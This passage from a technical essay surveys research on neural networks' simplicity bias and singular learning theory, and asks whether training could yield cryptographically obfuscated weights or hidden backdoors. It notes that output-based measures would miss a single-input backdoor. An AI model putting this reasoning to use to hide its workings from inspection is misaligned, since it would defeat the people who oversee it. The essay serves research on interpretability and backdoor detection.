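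De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied how many bits of an $n$-bit input must change before the network changes its answer, again for very wide ReLU networks. They proved that the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi \ln n)}$ bits away. If someone instead flips bits in random order, the average number needed grows in proportion to $n$, and is about $n/3$ in simulations. For a 1,000-bit input, these formulas give nearly 5 well-chosen flips or about 330 random ones, whereas a function whose answer to each input is decided by a coin flip needs on average about 1 well-chosen flip or 2 random ones.

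This property differs from low description length. Parity, which computes whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, takes one line of code, but flipping any input bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability that a random network computes parity is exponentially small in $n$. Random networks therefore favor simple functions with this property, not all functions with short descriptions.

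Their formulas also imply that flipping one bit of a 1,000-bit input changes a random ReLU network's answer at most about 2% of the time. A pseudorandom function must change its answer about half the time, because otherwise this quick test would distinguish it from coin flips. So a wide ReLU network with random weights will hardly ever compute a pseudorandom function, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any compression algorithm.

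### How the bias depends on the architecture

All of these results except the one on perceptrons depend at least partly on ReLU. De Palma and colleagues warn that with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. *Neural Redshift* studies this dependence in detail. For each architecture, it draws random weights and evaluates the network on a regular grid of points, which for two inputs gives a grayscale image. It then measures complexity by how much fine detail the image contains, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce the image, and how well the image compresses.

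Nearly every ReLU network produced a smooth, simple image, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply as depth and weights grew. Two standard components counteracted this increase. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, made the images from every architecture simpler. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity. Adding more units to a layer had no effect. One architecture, built from sine waves to favor no frequency over another, produced images that looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train this architecture, but it doesn't generalize, so it is useless in practice.

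Language models have a mix of these components. When an untrained GPT-2 generated 100 tokens from one random token, the sequences were relatively repetitive on average over 1,000 sets of random weights. Replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, while ReLU made them simpler. Premise 1 seems to hold for the usual design at the start of training, but someone could remove the bias by changing a few components.

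In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh activations to weaken the bias gradually. They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, this time with a ten-layer network, and raised the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Large weights push a tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

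Interpreting this result requires counting the functions at each level of complexity as well as comparing their probabilities. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely overall. The network with standard deviation 1 came close to this balance. With a slightly weaker preference for simple functions, higher levels of complexity would be more likely overall. For example, if the probabilities fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions of complexity 120 would together be $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely as the functions of complexity 20.

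With standard deviation 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so each of them would appear about once in $3 \times 10^{13}$ networks, and nearly all the functions the researchers sampled were complex. Complex functions so outnumber simple ones that a network can be unlikely to compute a simple function even when each simple function is far more likely than each complex one. The obfuscator's coin flips canceled out because of the same kind of counting.

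In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and doubts that we can learn much from it about real networks. The reply is that larger networks give similar results, even in the limit of infinite width, and that a network able to express $2^{128}$ functions isn't small for the purpose. This is a reasonable defense of using the setting to study why networks generalize, and the paper also reports a similar shift toward complexity in wider networks on images of handwritten digits. The small size is a bigger problem for cryptography, because anyone can list all 128 outputs of a seven-input network, so the function it computes can't hide a secret.

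Some bias may come from layering alone. In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) studies networks of logic gates without weights. Each layer has $k$ gates, and each gate computes a randomly chosen function of all $k$ values from the layer below. With $k = 2$ and one layer below the output gate, there are $16^3 = 4{,}096$ ways to choose the three gates. Of these, 680 produce the function that is always true and 680 the one that is always false, about 17% each, although each is only one of 16 possible functions. With three layers, each constant function's share rises to 31%, because once a layer gives two inputs the same pattern of values, no later layer can separate them.

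In Fink's networks, a function's probability depends only on how many 1s its truth table contains. The exclusive-or of two inputs and the function that copies the first input each have two 1s out of four, so both have a probability of 168 in 4,096. For larger $k$, a pseudorandom table with as many 1s as 0s would likewise be as common as a copy of one input. Fink's result therefore supports a bias toward functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, but it gives no reason to expect balanced functions to be simple.

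### What compression cannot detect

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers often use computable measures of complexity because they allow concrete comparisons, although simplicity can be defined in other ways. The choice of measure makes little difference for most purposes, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures roughly agree. However, all efficiently computable measures overestimate the complexity of pseudorandom functions.

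The Lempel-Ziv measure cuts a truth table into words from left to right. Each word is the shortest stretch that hasn't already appeared. A word costs $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the table, and the final score averages a forward and a backward reading. With five inputs, the table has 32 entries and each word costs 5 bits. The alternating table 0101... splits into 0, then 1, then one long repetition, for a score of 15 bits. Now fill the table with the first 32 binary digits of pi after the point:

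$$0 \cdot 01 \cdot 001000 \cdot 011 \cdot 11110 \cdot 11010 \cdot 10100 \cdot 01000$$

This makes eight words, and the backward reading also gives eight, so the score is 40 bits, more than the table contains. A table filled in by coin flips would typically score about the same.

At 32 entries the mistake is harmless, because no program for the digits of pi would be much shorter than the table. With 20 inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries. Suppose a pseudorandom generator fills it from a 128-bit seed, and the generator's code is a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The description length is then at most about 8,200 bits, but the Lempel-Ziv score will be around a million, because an efficient algorithm can't compress the table much more than it could compress a record of coin flips.

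With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a score of a million caps the function's probability at $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, while the true description length gives a much looser cap of $2^{-8{,}200}$. Both are tiny, but the gap shows how far the measured bound can be from the theoretical one. The network's size also limits the true description length. If the network has 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, the weights and a short evaluation program describe any function it computes in little more than 160,000 bits, so a score of a million must be at least several times too high.

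Dingle and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they require that maps not produce many pseudorandom outputs. A better compression algorithm could not solve it completely. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable prediction method can learn every computable pattern. Given any such method, one can build a sequence by repeatedly adding a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A program that contains the method can generate the whole sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Every real learner therefore fails on some patterns that have short programs, and a network's simplicity bias can match true description length only approximately.

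For networks whose visible behavior is pseudorandom, this error barely weakens the argument from simplicity bias. The functions they compute get high scores, and no high-scoring function was common in the seven-input experiments. The theorem on bit flips supports the same conclusion for large inputs. A standard network with random weights is therefore unlikely to compute something like $C_K$, the pseudorandom function in ARC's backdoor proof.

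The experiments give no information about whether a simple function is hidden in complicated weights, because the scores depend only on the network's outputs. Even a backdoor barely changes the score if it affects a single input. For example, a table of 1,048,576 zeros scores 20 bits. Changing one entry to a 1 splits the table into at most four words, so the score is at most 80 bits, and the function is still among the simplest that a network with 20 inputs can compute.

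## Simplicity bias during training

Training moves a network's weights away from their random starting values, so the preference for simple functions could fade, survive or grow. Researchers have looked for this preference by comparing trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the same data, and by recording what networks learn first.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

Imagine drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that make no mistakes on a training set $S$. Among the networks kept, a function $f$ that fits $S$ appears with probability

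$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is its probability under random weights and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing by $P(S)$ doesn't change the ranking, so any preference for simple functions in $P(f)$ carries over to the networks that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions with the same probabilities. SGD is the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

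In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, starting from different random weights and stopping each run as soon as the network made no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different functions. Literal random sampling would have taken far too long, so they instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the probabilities for infinitely wide networks.

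For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and random sampling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability under either method. The 913 functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The two methods also agreed well for image networks trained on pictures of clothing, and reasonably well for a network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the bias.

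This comparison would miss a backdoor unless its trigger was among the 100 test images. It also can't show whether SGD reaches the common functions through typical or unusual weights, because the Gaussian process produces outputs without any weights.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues actually sampled networks at random in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a method they called "guess and check". According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used a network with over 10,000 weights and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of images given 2 to 32 training examples. The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that answers by coin flip gets 32 labels right only about once in four billion tries. A network of this size can label every training example correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, yet the guessed networks did about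 as well as SGD, at least when compared at similar training loss. The group's explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that weights that generalize well fill much more of weight space than weights that fit the data but generalize badly.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to a poor starting point for SGD. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are so large that once a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss is already very low, the gradients nearly vanish, and training stalls. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check.

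The amount of data may explain why SGD has such a large lead here and almost none in the experiment with 10,000 images. Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, the smallest of which has about 76,000 weights. Random guesses would almost never fit hundreds of training images, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many weight settings produce each combination. With 30 training images of digits, the typical setting that fitted all of them got 28.5% of test images right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also narrowed with more data in most of the other cases, though not at every step.

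Guess and check means drawing random weights until some fit the training data, and how well it generalizes depends on the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes matrix factorization, in which a network of multiplied matrices must reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that for several activation functions, including tanh, guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. For linear networks, guess and check generalizes better as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent is known to generalize well in this setting, so some of its success there must come from gradient descent itself.

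In large language models, the answer also depends on the stage of training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried thousands of random changes to the weights of pretrained models, kept the 50 changed models that did best on a given task, and combined their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard further-training methods that used the same amount of computation, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Near an untrained model's weights, useful settings were so rare that only a step-by-step search such as gradient descent could find them.

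Premise 1, that gradient descent favors functions of low complexity, is therefore loosely worded. Much of the preference seems to come from the architecture and the distribution of random weights, and gradient descent adds its own, most visibly when data are scarce. The argument about obfuscation can still hold, because it only requires ordinary training to end at simple functions, whatever the cause. But the random-sampling results don't show how those functions are implemented. If gradient descent also chose *weights* the way random sampling does, one could estimate how often it would produce an obfuscated network from the share of weight space that such networks fill. The experiments don't establish that gradient descent chooses weights this way, because they compare labels and accuracies, not weights.

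### What networks learn first

A network can also show a simplicity bias in the order in which it learns. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Their measure is

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

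The first term is the information that the network's answer $F$ gives about the correct label $Y$. The second is the information $F$ still gives about $Y$ once the linear classifier's answer $L$ is known. The difference $\mu$ is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier can account for.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The network then became more accurate while keeping this simple solution, even when training continued until it fitted every example.

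Nakkiran and colleagues note that the boundary between the early network's two answers may be very complex even while its predictions mostly agree with those of a linear classifier. The measure tracks agreement on typical data, so it too would miss strange behavior on rare inputs.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so that missing it added much more to the error. This is partly because a ReLU network needs large weights to produce rapid wiggles, and gradient descent increases weights only gradually.

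Adding small random changes to the trained weights made the fast waves disappear well before the slow ones. This suggests that weights able to produce fast waves must be finely tuned to each other and fill little of weight space. One would expect the same from random sampling, which rarely finds functions that fill little of weight space.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias toward low frequencies in modern image classifiers. However, a more accurate network is not always simpler by this measure. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

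Networks can also learn simple statistics of their data before more complex ones, as Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) showed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and on each of three imitations of it, from the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs. The simplest imitation kept only the average image of each class and the correlations between pairs of pixels. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on the real images. Networks trained on two closer imitations, made with generative models, matched the one trained on real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, then, the network hardly uses anything in the photographs beyond averages and pairwise correlations.

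A single artificial neuron learned in the same order. It first used the difference between the two class averages, then the correlations, then finer statistics. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout training, so its function stayed equally simple even as it used more of the structure in its data.

Language models also tend to learn simpler patterns first. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 as evidence that transformers typically learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many. According to *Position* (2026), an article calling for more research on training dynamics, language models' predictions very early in training follow the overall frequency of each word. It also cites work that found a part of the network that forms early and predicts the next word from the current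 one alone. The article raises the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in our data happen to be simple. If so, the order of learning would be weaker evidence for a preference for short descriptions, and it would reveal little about behavior that depends on rare inputs.

### Useful features that networks ignore

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how far the bias can go when a simple and a complex feature compete. In their synthetic datasets, each example has 50 coordinates. The first is simple because one cut separates the positive examples from the negative ones. On each of the other coordinates, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, which take four or six cuts to separate. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly.

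To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some coordinates of each test example by replacing them with values from other examples, which breaks their link to the label. They then scored how well the network ranked the examples by label, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the one simple coordinate lowered the score to 0.5. Scrambling all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.0, so the networks had ignored them, even though they also carried good information about the label.

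Networks trained on images of a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, likewise relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another version of the synthetic data, the simple coordinate was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so relying on it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. The networks still used only that coordinate, although the complex coordinates would have allowed 100%.

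This is some of the most favorable evidence for the argument from simplicity bias. Training left out complex structure that duplicated a simple feature and, in the last case, even structure that would have improved the result. An obfuscated implementation of the same function would not improve the result at all. However, the experiment only measures which coordinates affect the output, so it doesn't show how tangled the weights are.

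### How the loss overrides the bias

The preference for simple functions does little to prevent networks from fitting data that no simple function fits. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. As Mingard and colleagues recount, SGD still reached zero training error, with only moderately more computation.

Random labels follow no short rule. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a random labeling takes about $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits to describe, even given all the images. Any function that fits the labeling must contain those bits, which are about twenty times the 8,000 bits of the hypothetical one-kilobyte obfuscator in the prior-odds calculation. The formula for $P_B(f \mid S)$ accounts for this because it gives functions that don't fit the data probability zero, however simple they are, and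 uses $P(f)$ only to weight the rest. High complexity therefore doesn't prevent training from finding a function when that complexity lowers the loss.

Some functions with very short descriptions, by contrast, are hard for networks to learn. The main example is parity, the odd-or-even test that random networks hardly ever compute. Researchers often explain the difficulty by the function's sensitivity,

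$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\big(f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big),$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. This is the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. With 101 input bits, the sensitivity of a majority vote is about 8, that of a function filled in by coin flips is about 50, and that of parity is 101, the maximum.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained why high sensitivity is a problem for transformers in particular. An attention layer averages over its inputs, so one bit in an input of $n$ bits typically shifts the average by only about $1/n$. To make the answer depend on that bit, the network has to magnify this tiny difference, which makes tiny errors in its weights matter too. According to the summary of their result in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions,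 which are weight settings where a slight change raises the loss steeply. Gradient descent has trouble finding such settings and staying in them, even for functions that a transformer can express, such as parity.

Sensitivity is an incomplete measure of which functions are simple for transformers. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) points out that it does not fully explain why the outputs of models such as GPT-2 depend on a small subset of their inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that transformers could learn the parity of 4 bits out of 20, even when random errors corrupted the inputs. Transformers did so more often than LSTMs, an older type of network with less bias toward simple functions.

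When trained on corrupted inputs, the transformers failed to learn most other functions of a few bits. They predicted the labels of corrupted inputs almost as well as possible, but computed the wrong function on clean ones. Noise obscures the effect of any single bit, so the best predictor for noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function, and the transformers learned something close to that predictor. Here the simplicity bias and the loss both favored a function other than the one that had generated the data.

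Parity is also hard for a reason that has nothing to do with attention. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of intermediate steps. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that parity becomes a product, and compare two targets:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

A network can learn the first target, the staircase, one input at a time. It finds $x_1$, which is useful by itself, then $x_2$, which is useful once it has $x_1$, and then $x_3$. For the second target, the product, knowing one or two of the relevant bits gives no advantage over guessing, so there is no gradual improvement to follow. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines a target's "leap" as the largest number of new inputs the network must learn at once. It conjectures that with $d$ inputs, training time grows as $d$ to a power proportional to the leap, and proves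 this for a representative class of functions and two-layer networks. The leap is 1 for the staircase, 3 for the product, and $k$ for the parity of $k$ bits.

Cryptographic functions are also hard to learn from examples. This is true of pseudorandom functions by definition, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random functions, and gradient descent on a network of practical size is an efficient algorithm. Peters and colleagues describe a related case, noisy parity, as an intractable learning problem, although with 4 bits out of 20 there are only 4,845 possible choices, few enough to learn in practice. The iO construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on the assumption that a variant of noisy parity is hard. The same difficulty probably makes it harder for training to reach an obfuscated implementation of an ordinary function, since programs obfuscated by known methods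 contain cryptographic components, and a half-finished component wouldn't lower the loss. But this is an inference about how training would have to proceed, and results on learning from examples don't prove it.

These obstacles are not inherent to gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, SGD can also learn that class by training a polynomial-size network with suitable starting weights. This includes parity without noise, which linear algebra can recover from slightly more than $n$ examples of $n$ bits each.

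The construction treats the network as a computer. Its architecture and starting weights encode the chosen learning algorithm, some weights serve as memory, and each SGD step on a single example writes to that memory. The construction needs small batches. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so gradients averaged over a large batch are almost the same whichever parity produced the labels, and a little noise hides the difference. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with large batches and noisy gradients therefore fails to learn parities, whatever the starting weights.

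The theorem also implies an exception to the point that gradient descent never runs an obfuscator. Someone could presumably choose a learning algorithm whose final step obfuscates what it has learned, then build a network that carries out that algorithm when trained with SGD. But they would have to write the algorithm into the starting weights, because ordinary random weights are astronomically unlikely to encode it by chance.

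## Why a simple function can have unreadable weights

The experiments on random and trained networks are evidence about which functions networks compute, but a preference among functions does not carry over to the implementations of any single function. Let $w$ be a particular setting of the weights that computes the function $f$. The probability that training ends at $w$ is

$$P(w) = P(f)\,P(w \mid f),$$

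where $P(f)$ is the probability of ending at any implementation of $f$, and $P(w \mid f)$ is the share of it that goes to $w$. If $w_0$ is a plain implementation of $f$ and $w_1$ an obfuscated one, then $P(f)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_0)} = \frac{P(w_1 \mid f)}{P(w_0 \mid f)}.$$

Premise 1 is a claim about $P(f)$, so a bias toward simple functions leaves these odds unchanged, however strong it is.

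Messy code often changes a function's output on some inputs, which might change a measure of the function's complexity. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) leaves every output the same, so both the loss and any such measure are identical for the plain and obfuscated versions. Any preference for the plain version must come from the gradient, which depends on the weights and so can differ between two implementations of the same function.

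### A simple function in eight units

The distance between two numbers, $|x_1 - x_2|$, takes two hidden units in a ReLU network:

$$|x_1 - x_2| = R(x_1 - x_2) + R(x_2 - x_1),$$

where $R(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Anyone can read this network. Now reorder the units, which changes no output. Then rescale them. Since $R(az) = aR(z)$ for any positive $a$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $a$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $a$ also changes nothing.

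Finally, add units that cancel. Two units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights would do, but they are easy to spot. A group of six is less obvious. Because $R(z) - R(-z) = z$, any $p$ and $q$ satisfy

$$[R(p) - R(-p)] + [R(q) - R(-q)] - [R(p+q) - R(-p-q)] = 0.$$

With $p = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $q = -x_1 + 2x_2$, the six units have incoming weights $(3,1)$, $(-3,-1)$, $(-1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$, and no two of them cancel on their own. Randomly rescaling all eight units and shuffling them into one of 40,320 possible orders turns the network into a table of 24 numbers with no visible connection to distance.

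A short program can still undo this. Each unit puts a crease in the function along the line where its input is zero. The program groups the units that share a line, adds up their creases, drops the groups whose total is zero, and collects the leftover linear terms. The result is a standard form, like the multiplied-out polynomial in the iO example, so the toy network is opaque only in the ordinary sense. For deep networks, a fast method that always found a standard form could also decide whether any given logical formula can ever be true, because a deep network can encode the formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists, so this approach is not expected to work for deep networks in general.

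Training can also produce tangled implementations of simple functions without deliberate scrambling. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so one picture shows the network's entire behavior, and the activity of each hidden unit can also be shown as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by SGD with the finished picture as its target. The evolved network mostly kept separate features separate. The SGD network was harder to read, even though it computed the same function, because several disconnected pieces handled what should have been one feature and interfered with each other. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code. They studied a toy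 domain and don't claim that SGD must always have this result.

### Flat regions and the learning coefficient

A defender of the argument can answer that training favors some weights over others, as well as some functions over others. If training picks weights roughly as random sampling does, an implementation that still works after small changes to its weights is more likely than one that breaks, because it fills more of weight space.

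Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define a network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in a region around the network's own weights where behavior stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1.2 billion bits of information. Networks that had overfitted their training data had smaller volumes than networks that generalized.

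Large volume implies a short description. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) shows this by describing a solution with a random seed and the number of draws needed to reach it. If solutions have total probability $p$, the number of draws almost always takes at most $\log_2(1/p) + 10$ bits to write down. The converse fails because an obfuscated program can be described briefly by the obfuscator and its seed, yet occupy a tiny volume. Volume is therefore a better basis for premise 3 than description length.

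Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies how such volumes shrink. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the multiplicity $m$ makes a smaller correction. With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $|w| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $V = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. With the flatter loss $w^4$, $\lambda = 1/4$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the weight has a range of 0.0002 under the first loss and 0.02 under the second. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$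 when the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions, so $\lambda = d/2$ in that case. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a large $\lambda$ means that few nearby settings keep the loss low, which indicates a more complex solution.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a sender can use a model to encode $n$ examples in a message about $\lambda \log n$ longer than if the sender knew the true distribution. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches that distribution exactly. With a million examples, each unit of $\lambda$ adds about 20 bits. A Bayesian learner penalizes $\lambda$ by the same amount, so between two equally accurate solutions whose $\lambda$ differs by 10, it favors the one with the smaller $\lambda$ by roughly $10^{60}$ to 1.

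This comparison also applies when the two solutions compute the same function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms for one function can have different local geometries, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one of them. Suppose a plain implementation requires exact values for 1,000 weights and an obfuscated one requires them for a million. Their coefficients are about 500 and 500,000, and with a million examples, the odds against any particular obfuscated implementation are about $10^{3{,}000{,}000}$ to 1.

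The obfuscator's coin flips offset part of this, because a weight that a coin flip can set freely doesn't have to take a particular value. In the prior-odds calculation, the coin flips canceled completely and only the obfuscator's length remained, but here every bit they don't set still counts. If coin flips set 99% of a 50-gigabyte obfuscated file, the remaining 1% would be 4 billion bits, fifty times the length of a 10-megabyte obfuscator. By this estimate, volume counts against cryptographic obfuscation more strongly than description length does.

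SGD may not follow these odds. Scherlis and Belrose think training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian distribution, partly because SGD departs from it at small scales. They find it more reasonable that training ends up in a given low-loss region with probability proportional to that region's volume. This weaker claim would be enough for the argument here if plain and obfuscated implementations lie in separate regions.

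Even so, a preference for low $\lambda$ need not favor readable weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. This answers an old objection to flatness as a measure, which is that rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function. For example, take a unit with incoming weight $a$, outgoing weight $b$ and loss $(ab-1)^2$. Moving from $a = b = 1$ to $a = 1000$, $b = 0.001$ leaves the function unchanged but raises the steepest curvature from 4 to about 2 million, while $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both points. For the same reason, the reordering and rescaling that made the toy network hard to read leave $\lambda$ unchanged.

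Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether estimates of $\lambda$ track how compressible a model is. They compressed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, for example by rounding the weights to fewer bits, and recorded how much compression each model could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates of $\lambda$ tended to be less compressible, and for rounding the relation was linear over much of training. This supports $\lambda$ as a measure of how much information the weights contain. The experiments did not directly test how legible that information is, and all the models were ordinary language models.

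### Weight decay and low rank

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. In the toy network, it would remove nearly everything that makes the weights hard to read. Rescaling a unit changes its penalty, which is lowest at one particular scale. At that scale, the two useful units have a total penalty of about 5.7, and the six canceling units add another 36. Shrinking the outgoing weights of those six by the same factor keeps their sum at zero, so the penalty can fall steadily until they vanish, without changing the function.

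An obfuscated circuit has no known path of this kind. Its gates don't need large weights. For bits $x$ and $y$, $R(x+y-1)$ computes "and", and $R(x+y) - 2R(x+y-1)$ computes "exclusive or". The penalty therefore grows with the number of gates. It would be prohibitive for current iO constructions, but much smaller for a construction with close to the theoretical minimum overhead.

Once an obfuscated implementation exists, weight decay can't reliably restore the original. Training is an efficient algorithm, so if it could turn the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits back into the originals, anyone could use it to tell the versions apart, and the obfuscation would be insecure. Further training might replace the obfuscated implementation with a new one learned from its outputs, but only if the function is learnable from examples. So if weight decay helps, it does so mainly by preventing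 obfuscated structure from forming.

A preference for low rank works differently. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The 2025 paper *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* gives $\lambda = r(2d-r)/2$ for a linear network that passes $d$ inputs through $r$ hidden units. With $d = 100$, $\lambda$ is 950 at rank 10 and 5,000 at rank 100. Weight decay also favors low rank, because the smallest possible penalty for two multiplied matrices is proportional to the sum of their product's singular values, which measure how strongly the product acts in each direction.

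A low-rank bias limits how much of a large layer can take part in cryptographic mixing, but it doesn't rule out a compact cipher. Cryptographic steps often mix all their inputs without losing information, and a linear step that does so has full rank. For a step that mixes 256 values, that rank is 256, which is only 6% of full rank in a layer 4,096 units wide. A low-rank bias also doesn't make the remaining directions intelligible. Scrambling the hidden coordinates of a linear network with a random invertible matrix, and undoing this in the next layer, doesn't change the rank.

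### Encodings that tolerate errors

The volume argument against obfuscation assumed that a million weights all had to be right. An encoding with error correction might avoid that requirement. Murfet and Troiani study this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose programs are tables of instructions. They let a simulator misread entries of the table with small probabilities, which places ordinary programs in a continuous space where $\lambda$ is defined. If a program gives the right answer despite any $C$ misreadings among $d_J$ possible ones, then

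$$\lambda_J \le \frac{d_J}{2(C+1)},$$

where the subscript means that only those $d_J$ kinds of error can occur.

One example is a six-line program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. There are 30 ways to misread an entry. When the program runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, 24 of these misreadings never matter if they occur alone, so the bound for those 24 falls from 12 to 6.

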